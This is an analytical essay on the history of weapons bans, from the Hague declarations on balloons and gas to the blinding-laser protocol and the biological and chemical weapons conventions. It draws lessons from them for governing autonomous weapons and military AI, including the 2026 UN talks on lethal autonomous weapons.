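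Crozier agreed that the balloons of his day should be banned. Nobody could steer them, so their bombs might hit people outside the battle without helping the side that dropped them. His official report called balloons "such an uncertain means of injury that they cannot be used with any accuracy". But he expected inventors to improve them. He told the conference that a later craft might strike the decisive point of a battlefield at the decisive moment, which would shorten the fighting and spare people elsewhere. The delegates were proposing to permanently ban a weapon they had no experience of. They could instead ban it for five years and extend the ban if it was still inaccurate.

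Crozier's objection, like Dario Amodei's to fully autonomous weapons, depended on conditions that could change, but Crozier put a time limit on his. The proceedings and a later study of the American delegation support the view that he wanted a temporary ban, although one early commentary on the conference claims that he pressed for a permanent one.

### What happened when the term ended

The ban expired on 4 September 1905, according to a note on the declarations reproduced by lagen.nu. The second Hague conference did not meet until 1907, so the ban lapsed before governments reviewed it. By then engineers had built airships that could be steered, and aeroplanes were improving quickly.

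Belgium proposed a renewal that August. Papers Past's *The Peace Convention*, a newspaper report from the time, says the British delegate Lord Reay argued that land and sea gave armies enough room to fight and that the air should be left free of fighting. Thirty countries supported Belgium's proposal, five, including France and Russia, opposed it, and nine abstained. Germany's support was conditional on unanimity, which was not reached.

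France then led the world in military aviation and Germany had a large fleet of airships, while Britain and the United States, which both accepted the renewed ban, had almost no military aircraft. Britain had refused to sign in 1899, and probably changed its mind because an airship could fly over the navy that protected it. Countries seem to have decided based on how advanced their own military aviation was, rather than whether bombs had become accurate, the question Crozier had wanted them to consider.

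Of the 44 countries, 27 accepted a new declaration. It had no fixed end date and was to last "for a period extending to the close of the Third Peace Conference". War broke out before that conference could meet, and it has never been held, so the declaration is formally still in force. It has had almost no effect, because it applies only in a war between countries that joined it and ceases to apply once a country that did not join enters the war. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join.

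Italy dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, during its war with Turkey in Libya. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission claims that Italian balloon bombing in that war violated the 1899 declaration, as did Japan's use of balloons against Russia in 1904 and 1905. The charge against Italy is wrong, because the 1899 ban had expired six years earlier. The 1907 declaration did not apply either, because Turkey had signed it but Italy had not, as the legal note *Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* explains. The dates are consistent with the charge against Japan, but the Japanese may have used their balloons only for observation.

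All the main powers bombed enemy cities in the First World War. In May 1942 the US War Department told its forces that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". Bombing was still very inaccurate. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as having attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. By Crozier's reasoning, governments should have kept the ban for decades longer than they did.

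The two declarations show two ways a sunset clause can go wrong. The first ended on a date unrelated to the state of the technology, while the second depended on an event that never happened. The US Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons could fail in the same way as the second declaration, because they are to last until the technology matures. A scheduled review, with the ban continuing until governments voted to lift it, would have suited Crozier's argument better. It probably would not have stopped the bombing, because France and Germany could still have refused to take part.

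The conference of 1907 did produce one rule that lasted. France proposed adding the words "by any means whatsoever" to the existing prohibition on bombarding undefended towns, to cover attacks from the air. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts 2015), a survey by an American military lawyer, describes this as part of a longer shift from restricting aircraft to restricting what they may attack. The new words protected few people in either world war, and governments did not agree detailed rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977. But the rule did not become obsolete when aircraft changed, because it restricted targets.

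The 1907 declaration may still restrict the United States. Ukraine has sent balloons carrying explosives and attack drones into Russia, and some have reached Moscow. Neither country is bound by the declaration, but the United States and China both joined it and neither has formally withdrawn. If they fought each other without allies, the declaration would forbid the United States to copy the Ukrainian method, unless China denied that it was still bound. The Pentagon's law of war manual lists the declaration among documents of mainly historical value. Richard recommends that the United States formally withdraw before the question arises.

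This is an example of the problem Emil Michael described, but a mild one, because the government has had more than a century to leave and can still do so by giving notice.

### Mahan's objection to banning gas shells

Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval historian and another American delegate in 1899, opposed the ban on gas shells. He argued that nobody had put such a shell into service or tested one properly, so the delegates could not know whether it would be decisive or whether it would cause more suffering than weapons they already accepted. He thought it inconsistent to worry about choking men with gas while allowing a torpedo to sink a warship at night and drown hundreds of sailors. He said that people had always called new weapons barbarous, and that the weapons "have nevertheless eventually been adopted".

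Neither Crozier nor Mahan knew how the weapons would develop. Crozier accepted a short ban on balloon bombing because the weapon was bad in its present form, whereas Mahan refused to ban gas shells because none yet existed to judge. The other delegates went ahead without him. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as reproduced by the ICRC, the parties promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" and set no end date. The United States never joined, and Britain did not join until 1907.

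On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over French and Algerian trenches. Germany and France had both accepted the declaration. Germany's defenders argued that a cylinder standing in a trench is not a projectile, and that the French had used irritant gas first. Earlier in the war, German gunners had fired shells that combined an irritant with shrapnel or explosive, so that spreading gas was not their "sole object".

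The argument about cylinders was a defensible reading of the declaration's words but a much weaker reading of what the delegates had meant, and a separate Hague rule already prohibited poison and poisoned weapons. British troops released their own chlorine from cylinders at Loos that September. From 1916 both sides fired gas shells in large numbers, which the declaration plainly prohibited. The loophole helps explain how gas warfare began, but not why it continued after the armies stopped relying on the loophole. By then each side feared leaving the other with an advantage, and a tighter text would probably have made little difference.

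The war supplied the evidence that Mahan had said was missing. Gas maimed and terrified soldiers but did not win the war for either side. Some scientists later defended it with an argument similar to Mahan's, pointing out that it killed a smaller share of the men it injured than shells did. Governments were not persuaded, and in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 they prohibited the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". This wording removed both loopholes, because it mentions neither projectiles nor a sole object. The protocol also banned bacteriological warfare, which hardly any army was yet equipped to wage.

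The Protocol still allowed countries to make and store gas, and many joined on condition that they could reply in kind, which turned it into a promise not to use gas first. States did not ban stockpiles until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Italy broke the Protocol in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq broke it against Iran in the 1980s, in both cases against an enemy that could do little to retaliate. In the Second World War, the main European armies held large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation was presumably a major reason, so it is hard to credit the treaty alone.

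### How the laser ban came about

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers during the talks that produced the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980. Other governments refused because they disagreed about whether blinding counts as unnecessary suffering and worried about how a ban would affect the lasers their forces already used to measure distances and mark targets. The ICRC held expert meetings on the subject between 1989 and 1991. Doctors described how a laser can boil the water in the eye or cause a small explosion at the back of it, and no treatment could restore victims' sight. Campaigners compared the injury to the gas blindness of the First World War, which helped the public imagine a weapon that nobody had seen used.

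By 1995 blinding laser weapons were close to existing. Human Rights Watch reported that the US Army had at least ten laser systems in development, though Watts thinks they were meant mainly to disable optical sensors rather than eyes. A Chinese company was offering to export a portable laser that could damage eyesight.

The United States opposed a ban that January. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, told a preparatory meeting that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", as Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reported. He objected that a ban might catch other lasers by accident, and did not claim that the armed forces needed to blind people. Later that year Defense Secretary William Perry ruled out lasers designed to blind, and the department cancelled a laser programme. Human Rights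 Watch's hard lobbying in Washington probably contributed to the change, as did the wording negotiators had found, which protected other lasers and so removed the reason Matheson had given.

Governments adopted the ban on blinding lasers on 13 October 1995 as a protocol to the 1980 convention, according to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision".

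The protocol bans only laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, so a rangefinder that happens to blind somebody is not prohibited. It applies even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions", which closes the gap left by the words "sole object" in the gas declaration. Permanent blindness means an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision below 20/200 in both eyes. The ban covers only damage to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, so it does not protect a gunner looking through a magnifying sight. A separate article confirms that the ban does not cover accidental blinding by lasers aimed at optical equipment.

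The parties may not use or transfer such weapons, but the protocol does not ban developing or producing them. The parties must also take feasible precautions, such as training, to avoid blinding people with their other lasers. They may still use rangefinders, target markers, dazzlers that blind for a few moments, and lasers powerful enough to burn. A soldier may lawfully kill an enemy with a laser but may not use one designed to blind him permanently. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls this distinction "morally bizarre" but explainable.

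The narrow wording proved useful when cheap drones became a threat. The US Navy tried a laser against drones and small boats in 2014, and American and Israeli forces have since shot down drones with lasers in combat. Michael's laser over a base of sleeping soldiers is a weapon of this kind. The drafters in Vienna did not have to foresee it, because the protocol bans only laser weapons designed to blind people. This is the best historical answer to the claim that a fixed prohibition must block uses its drafters cannot predict. A ban on all battlefield lasers would have blocked these defenses, as Matheson feared.

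### The record since 1995

In 2015 Watts counted 104 parties to the protocol on blinding lasers, including most of the major military powers but not Iran, North Korea, South Korea, Egypt or Syria. Crootof wrote the same year that no party had ever violated the protocol and that no country had used a permanently blinding laser in an armed conflict.

Complaints since then have mostly been about dazzling. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some of its sailors. Neither incident took place in a war or reportedly caused permanent blindness, so neither establishes a breach of the protocol. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the protocol and have fought a full-scale war since 2022, but there seems to be no well-documented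 use of a blinding laser by either side.

Some breaches would be hard for outsiders to detect. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the protocol has no provisions for verifying compliance. An army could build a strong dazzler, describe its effects as temporary and turn up the power, and investigators would have to prove what its designers had intended. Large-scale use would be much harder to hide, because many soldiers would have the same unusual injury. There is therefore good evidence that no army has made blinding lasers a regular weapon, but weaker evidence that no one has used one once or twice.

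| | Balloon bombing (1899, 1907) | Gas shells (1899) | Blinding lasers (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Anything dropped from balloons or similar new craft | Projectiles whose sole object is to spread gas | Lasers designed to blind unaided eyes permanently |
| Term | Five years, then until a conference that never met | No end date | No end date |
| Military value given up | Little in 1899, a great deal by 1914 | Unknown in 1899, considerable but not decisive in the war | Little, since other weapons do similar work |
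| Obedience | Hardly tested, because its conditions were so rarely met | Broken in the First World War | No confirmed breach |

### Why the laser ban held

The simplest explanation is that armies gave up very little. A laser travels in a straight line and hits only what the operator can see, so it can't reach anyone a rifle couldn't. Watts contrasts it with incendiary weapons, which can reach soldiers inside bunkers. Incendiaries also cause terrible suffering, but governments have only restricted their use near civilians. Crootof adds that temporary dazzlers, which American forces used in Iraq, can often serve the same military purpose as a laser that blinds permanently.

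However, a weapon's low military value when governments sign a ban is not enough to make the ban last. Balloons were nearly useless in 1899, and support for that ban fell away as soon as aircraft became useful. The laser ban has lasted because blinding people remained of little military value even as lasers became more useful. Its drafters may have judged this well or been lucky. The protocol has not yet been tested by a situation in which only a blinding laser would save an army.

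Narrow drafting is another possible explanation. The laser ban's narrow wording won over the Americans and has let armies adopt new lasers without breaking the rule. Yet the gas declaration was also narrow, and this gave Germany an excuse. It covered shells but not cylinders, so an army could inflict the prohibited harm by a permitted method. The lasers left outside the later ban, such as those that measure distance or burn drones, have purposes other than blinding. Narrow wording seems to help if it singles out a harm that armies do not need to cause, and to fail if it prohibits only one way of causing the harm.

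Human Rights Watch concludes from the laser protocol that governments should act before a weapon spreads, and in 2015 it urged them to use the protocol as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons. Acting early made agreement easier because no army had to give up weapons it relied on. But governments also acted early on balloons and gas, so timing cannot explain why only the laser ban lasted.

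Public revulsion only sometimes leads governments to give up a weapon. Horror at permanent blindness, which doctors could not treat, clearly influenced the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Watts finds that countries give up weapons more readily when ordinary medicine cannot treat the wounds, as with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. But revulsion did not prevent the use of gas in 1915, and it has not persuaded the nuclear powers to give up their nuclear weapons. It seems to matter most when giving up the weapon is a small military loss.

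### Which weapons accept regulation

Watts generalized from observations like these to a theory that six features of a weapon affect whether governments will regulate it: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether medicine can treat the wounds it causes, how much it disrupts the existing military or social order, and how notorious it is. He thinks effectiveness is probably the most important. Crootof combined his list with her own to get 12 traits of successful bans, including a clear and narrow scope, the availability of other means to the same military end, and violations that outsiders can identify.

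Watts's survey covers only 13 kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear bombs, and twelve traits are enough to explain almost any outcome among so few cases. The lists also disagree in places. Watts reports that weapons without familiar predecessors are prone to suppression, whereas Crootof expects bans to succeed when a weapon is not novel. Both could be right if novel weapons attract more attempts at a ban and those attempts usually fail, but then novelty predicts little by itself.

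Effectiveness is hard to judge in advance. Watts counts chemical weapons as relatively ineffective because they act slowly, cost a lot and can blow back on the side that uses them. Governments learned much of this by using them in war. In 1899 neither Mahan nor his opponents could have said whether gas would prove ineffective, like the blinding laser, or effective, like the aeroplane. Watts concedes that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than any feature of the weapon.

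Both theories suggest that a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to achieve. Crootof found that only one of the traits on her list, the energy of the campaigners, favoured a ban. The weapons can react faster than people and go where people would die, armies already have some of them, and an inspector can't easily see how much of a machine's behaviour is autonomous. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, found mixed signs but thought a specific treaty unlikely in the near future, mainly because governments were unsure how effective the weapons would be. By 2026 American officials were planning a command for autonomous warfare, so that uncertainty has probably diminished. On Watts's theory, this makes governments less willing to give the weapons up.

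Human Rights Watch had already argued that the power of these weapons makes a ban more urgent. Crootof objects that this does not make governments any more willing to accept one. If the harm is bad enough, a campaigner may still reasonably push for a ban that will probably fail.

A more promising objection to Crootof's forecast is that she scored autonomous weapons as a single class. Lasers as a class would also have scored badly in 1995, because they were effective, widely deployed and still improving, but governments succeeded by banning one small part of the class. A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people might score better on scope and on the value given up than a ban on all autonomous weapons. It would still score badly on detection, because a weapon that targets vehicles and one that targets people may differ only in their software, which an army could change overnight.

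## Treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons by purpose

The Hague delegates of 1899 banned gas shells, and German troops later got around the ban by releasing gas from cylinders. Governments avoided that mistake in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Each treaty names the purposes for which a state may hold a dangerous agent and forbids holding it for any other, so neither ban depends on a list of forbidden substances. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, although neither text contains the phrase. Both treaties are permanent, yet their drafters did not have to predict what biologists and chemists would discover.

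### How the criterion works

Under Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

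Article II of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, defines toxic chemicals as those that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through their action on life processes, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as fuelling rockets with a poisonous propellant; and law enforcement, including riot control.

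Suppose a chemist in 2030 discovers a compound that was unknown when the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed in 1993 and that kills in doses of a few milligrams. It counts as a toxic chemical under the treaty because of its effect on the body, even though nobody has listed it. A defence laboratory may make five grams to test gas masks, since both the type and the quantity fit a protective purpose. If the laboratory makes half a tonne, mask testing cannot explain the quantity, and the compound is a chemical weapon even before it is loaded into a munition. If doctors later find that a tiny dose treats a disease, a drug company may produce it for that use without any change to the treaty.

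The drug company's case is relevant to Emil Michael's complaint that exceptions cover only the uses somebody has already thought of, because "peaceful purposes" is a category that allows uses nobody imagined in 1993. Inspectors can't observe what a laboratory's director intends, so the test of type and quantity also gives them evidence of purpose that they can check by weighing the chemicals on site.

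### How the treaties keep up with science

Parties to the biological treaty hold a review conference about every five years, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies for AI policy. There they agree on how to interpret the text. In 1986 they confirmed that it covers both protein and non-protein toxins, as *Military Importance of Natural Toxins and Their Analogs* notes. In 1996 they confirmed that it covers agents made with the help of genome research, and that it forbids using biological weapons, although Article I does not mention use. Such statements make it harder for a government to claim that a new technique falls outside the ban, though they do not widen the ban itself.

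The chemical treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. The ban also covers chemicals that are not on these lists. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Novichoks were not on any schedule at the time. A state that made one for an assassination still broke the treaty, because murder is not a permitted purpose. However, a laboratory making small amounts for research did not have to report them, although it would have had to report sarin.

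The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to the strictest list on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia objected at first but changed its position after other states accepted its proposal to add further chemicals, the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports. The members adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. They added five families of compounds, the first additions since the treaty came into force in 1997, according to Chemistry World.

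*The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*, a scientific review, calls the schedules too rigid for modern chemistry and says that chemists designed Novichoks to avoid matching the listed compounds. This is a fair criticism of the inspection system but not of the ban itself, which covered Novichoks throughout the 22 years when nobody updated the schedules.

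### The dispute over law enforcement

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas for law enforcement, such as controlling riots, but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. It does not define "law enforcement". In October 2002, Russian special forces used a secret chemical, probably derived from the anaesthetic fentanyl, to sedate everyone in a Moscow theatre where armed Chechen separatists were holding about 900 people. The troops then stormed the building and shot the gunmen. The chemical killed more than 120 hostages, according to *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons* (Crowley and Dando, 2024).

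Tear gas irritates the eyes and skin and soon wears off. Chemicals that act on the central nervous system can make people unconscious or confused, and the gap between a dose that works and one that kills can be very small. In December 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided by 85 votes to 10 that using such chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement, so police may not use them this way (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). The US State Department had long suspected some countries of hiding offensive work behind the treaty's exemption for law enforcement, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*.

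Russia had set out its objections that March in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021). It complained that the draft did not list the chemicals it covered and that no treaty defined law enforcement, which Russia considered each state's internal affair. It also argued that the proposal would create new duties, so Russia wanted a formal amendment that each state would have to ratify. Russia warned of harm to the makers of inhaled medicines, but this objection was weak because the decision does not address medical or other permitted uses.

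Its complaint about definitions was stronger. Crowley and Dando support the decision but also criticise it for not defining the chemicals, and they point out that it leaves out gases and drugs fired from dart guns. China, Iran, Russia and Syria declared that the members had exceeded their powers and that the decision had no legal effect. The State of Palestine (2021) abstained on procedural grounds but did not object to the aim. Supporters regard the decision as an interpretation of duties every member already has, but in practice the countries that most needed persuading can continue to act on their own interpretation.

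The 2021 decision rests partly on a safety objection, which would weaken if pharmacologists found a drug that could safely put a crowd to sleep. The British Medical Association concluded in 2007 that no such drug existed or was likely to exist in the foreseeable future. Even if one were found, critics would still fear a gradual return to chemical warfare. The decision states that its conclusion reflects "the current state of scientific and technological progress" and asks the OPCW's scientific advisers to keep the subject under review. The members can therefore revisit their interpretation of the permanent rule as the science changes.

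### Breaches and missing inspectors

The Soviet Union helped draft the biological treaty and then ran the largest known programme in violation of it. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s that also made vaccines and medicines. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme only in 1992. Article I plainly covered everything the programme produced, so better wording would not have prevented it. Permitted work on vaccines provided a cover story, and no other government had a right to inspect the sites.

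The biological treaty still has no formal verification mechanism. Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss violators and expose the country's biodefence work and its companies' secrets. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence* calls for on-site inspections and digital monitoring.

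Less than two months after the United States rejected the protocol, The New York Times revealed some secret American biodefence projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, and the Pentagon planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that might resist the vaccine. Officials said they needed to know what they were defending against. Critics replied that the treaty's paragraph on delivery equipment contains no exception for protective work. The officials may well have been sincere, but other governments had to rely on their word. Quantity is also weaker evidence of purpose in biology than in chemistry, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample.

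The chemical treaty has inspectors, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. But Syria broke the treaty. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up its declared chemicals. Its forces then began dropping chlorine from helicopters. Chlorine is not on the treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals, because industry needs huge amounts of it to treat water and make plastics, so Syria could keep ordinary supplies. Under the treaty's purpose criterion, a cylinder of chlorine became a chemical weapon once soldiers intended to drop it on a town. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to blame the Syrian air force for the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people.

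Syria could not claim a loophole, as Germany had in 1915, and its government instead denied the attacks. Enforcement therefore depended on establishing what had happened. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for attacks, according to al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018). In April 2021, seven years after the first chlorine attacks, they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The Algemeiner's *Syria Loses Chemical Weapons Watchdog Voting Rights After Poison Gas Findings* (2021) called that penalty largely symbolic.

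### Proposals to use the method for AI

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* cites both treaties as evidence that governments can ban a weapon without stifling peaceful uses of the same technology. The paper proposes a duty to keep "meaningful human control over the use of force". Because the duty applies to conduct and not to a particular system, Human Rights Watch expects it to cover weapons nobody has foreseen.

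*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects to rules that single out AI models by the computing power used to train them. It argues that governments regulate biological and chemical agents for their effects, and should regulate AI by its intended use and foreseeable effects. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by contrast, takes the chemical weapons treaty's supply controls and inspections as a model for supervising the computing power behind advanced AI.

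The chemical treaty supports both papers, since it bans weapons by purpose and uses a list of chemicals to guide inspections. An AI agreement could presumably ban a use permanently while inspectors worked from a changing list of models or data centres. But governments would have to update that list much faster than they update the chemical one. The Novichok amendment took almost 20 months to go from proposal to taking effect, and a developer may replace a frontier model several times in that time.

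Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, has also published the argument that treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability. The same argument holds that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain by slowing everyone else down. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also think AI is hard to control because it is general-purpose, but they propose steps that could make future agreements more likely.

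The difficulty of counting chips or models is a strong argument against capping them, but a weaker one against banning particular uses of AI. Chlorine also has many uses, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans its use as a weapon without limiting how much industry makes. A similar ban on uses of AI would be harder to verify, because software leaves less evidence than chlorine does.

### Surveillance and attack without approval

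The criterion suits a ban on mass surveillance well. One possible clause, not taken from any proposal, would forbid armed forces to compile records on their own country's residents by any method, except in types and quantities consistent with a listed purpose, such as vetting staff or carrying out a warrant. The clause would allow Michael's example of looking up one person's LinkedIn page if that person had applied for a job, but it would prohibit a file on 50 million people, whether analysts, Claude or a system built in 2046 had assembled it.

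Such a clause would also avoid the problem with the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's contract, because auditors would not have to guess what an analyst had meant to do. If a foreign search also collected Americans' records, auditors could order the department to delete those it did not need. But they would need access to the department's databases, since nobody can detect a copied file from outside. A government would probably seek an exception for national security, and that phrase could cause the same problem as "law enforcement" in the chemical treaty.

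The criterion would work poorly for a ban on attacking without human approval. A drone that waits for approval and one that does not may both exist to destroy tanks, so purpose does not distinguish them, and neither does type or quantity. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for limits on these weapons, warned in its *Working Paper #2* (2018) that converting a semi-autonomous weapon to full autonomy might take only a software switch. Half a tonne of nerve agent is evidence of what its owner plans to do with it, but an inspector could not tell from counting 100 drones how they would operate in a war.

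Human Rights Watch's duty of control has no test of type and quantity like the criterion's. It relies on the word "meaningful" to separate lawful weapons from unlawful ones, and that word is as open to interpretation as "appropriate" in Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch also proposes banning weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people as targets. That proposal is closer to a ban by purpose, because a weapon's intended target is part of its purpose.

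Drafters could also copy the structure of the chemical treaty more directly by forbidding every weapon that attacks without human approval unless it serves a permitted purpose, such as shooting down missiles and drones. This rule would allow the interceptor and the laser in Michael's examples, along with defensive weapons not yet invented. It would forbid a swarm that hunts tanks by itself, however reliable it became. Michael could fairly object that the uses he cannot predict include offensive ones. Drafters would have to persuade governments to give those up in advance, and inspectors would still have to check that nobody had reprogrammed a defensive weapon to attack.

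## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed since 2014 whether to give up any autonomous weapons in advance. On 21 November 2026 they put off the decision for two more years at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which governments banned blinding lasers. Meeting in Geneva, they told a group of experts to write an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. The group's mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reported that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said governments would decide at the end of the group's work whether the text should be binding, voluntary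 or a mixture. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

The convention is a framework to which its 128 parties can add a protocol for each kind of weapon. They added the last one, on unexploded munitions, in 2003. Because they decide by consensus, a few objectors can shape any compromise. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reported that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol. Seven countries wanted to finish a year earlier. The conference kept Schialer's end date but not his commitment to a protocol. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, says that Russia dragged out the talks to resist stricter limits and that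 the United States also opposed binding rules.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The experts will start from a text that their predecessors adopted on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can kill by "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator. The definition had varied between earlier drafts, and governments had never agreed on one before.

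In a transcribed United Nations meeting, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that "capable" applies to the whole description, so a system's purpose and main function don't matter. A drone that can be switched between attacking with and without approval would therefore seem to count in both modes, which avoids having to tell such drones apart by purpose. The definition also covers weapons that operators always supervise closely, so although it can identify what governments want to regulate, few would agree to ban everything it covers.

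In den Bosch also distinguished a class of targets from a particular group that the attackers have picked themselves. Directive 3000.09 does the same, so both treat a swarm sent to destroy any tank of a certain model as autonomous.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari finds the definition hard to apply to networks. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a network where any sensor can feed any weapon, the components that make up the "system" may change during a battle. States might then have to review equipment that is not a weapon, because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. On that reading, targeting software such as Maven could become part of an autonomous weapon if an army connected it to drones that fire without approval.

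Emil Michael's laser is a doubtful case. Shooting down a drone kills nobody, but the same laser might be able to hit a crewed aircraft.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Most governments now favour what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The fullest public version is the *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft by the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS). It prohibits aiming autonomous weapons at civilians, and using any that cannot comply with the law of war or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. States could keep unlawful systems only for training and developing countermeasures, "in the minimum quantity necessary", which resembles the quantity test in the chemical weapons treaty.

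These prohibitions mostly repeat existing law, since a weapon that can't be used lawfully is already illegal. Aiming the weapons at civilians would stay forbidden even if the technology improved, but the other prohibitions depend on how a system performs. If engineers make a prohibited swarm predictable and accurate enough, it moves into the regulated group. Michael could accept this kind of rule without predicting anything.

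The regulatory half would change more. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should provide by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may make by itself. They should also confine the system to a defined area and to military objects, and either be able to deactivate it in time or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself. The directive lets Pentagon officials set some of these limits case by case, but the draft would make them an international expectation. It gives no numbers, however, and says only that states "should" take most of the measures.

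The text adopted in September is weaker. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Brazil and France listed further gaps at a preparatory meeting a few days later (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
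|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No mention |
| Ethics | States should ensure due regard for ethical considerations | No mention |
| Engineers' changes to a weapon | Review if they significantly affect targeting or effects | For further discussion |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | For further discussion |

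The September text affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and the American delegate praised the paragraphs that explain those ideas. But governments disagree about what those ideas mean in practice. Before the group adopted the text, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey added that "must" only restates obligations a state already has.

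### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's proposal goes further than either text. It would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict all others. The ICRC has argued for this since 2021 and did so again after the November conference, according to Anews.

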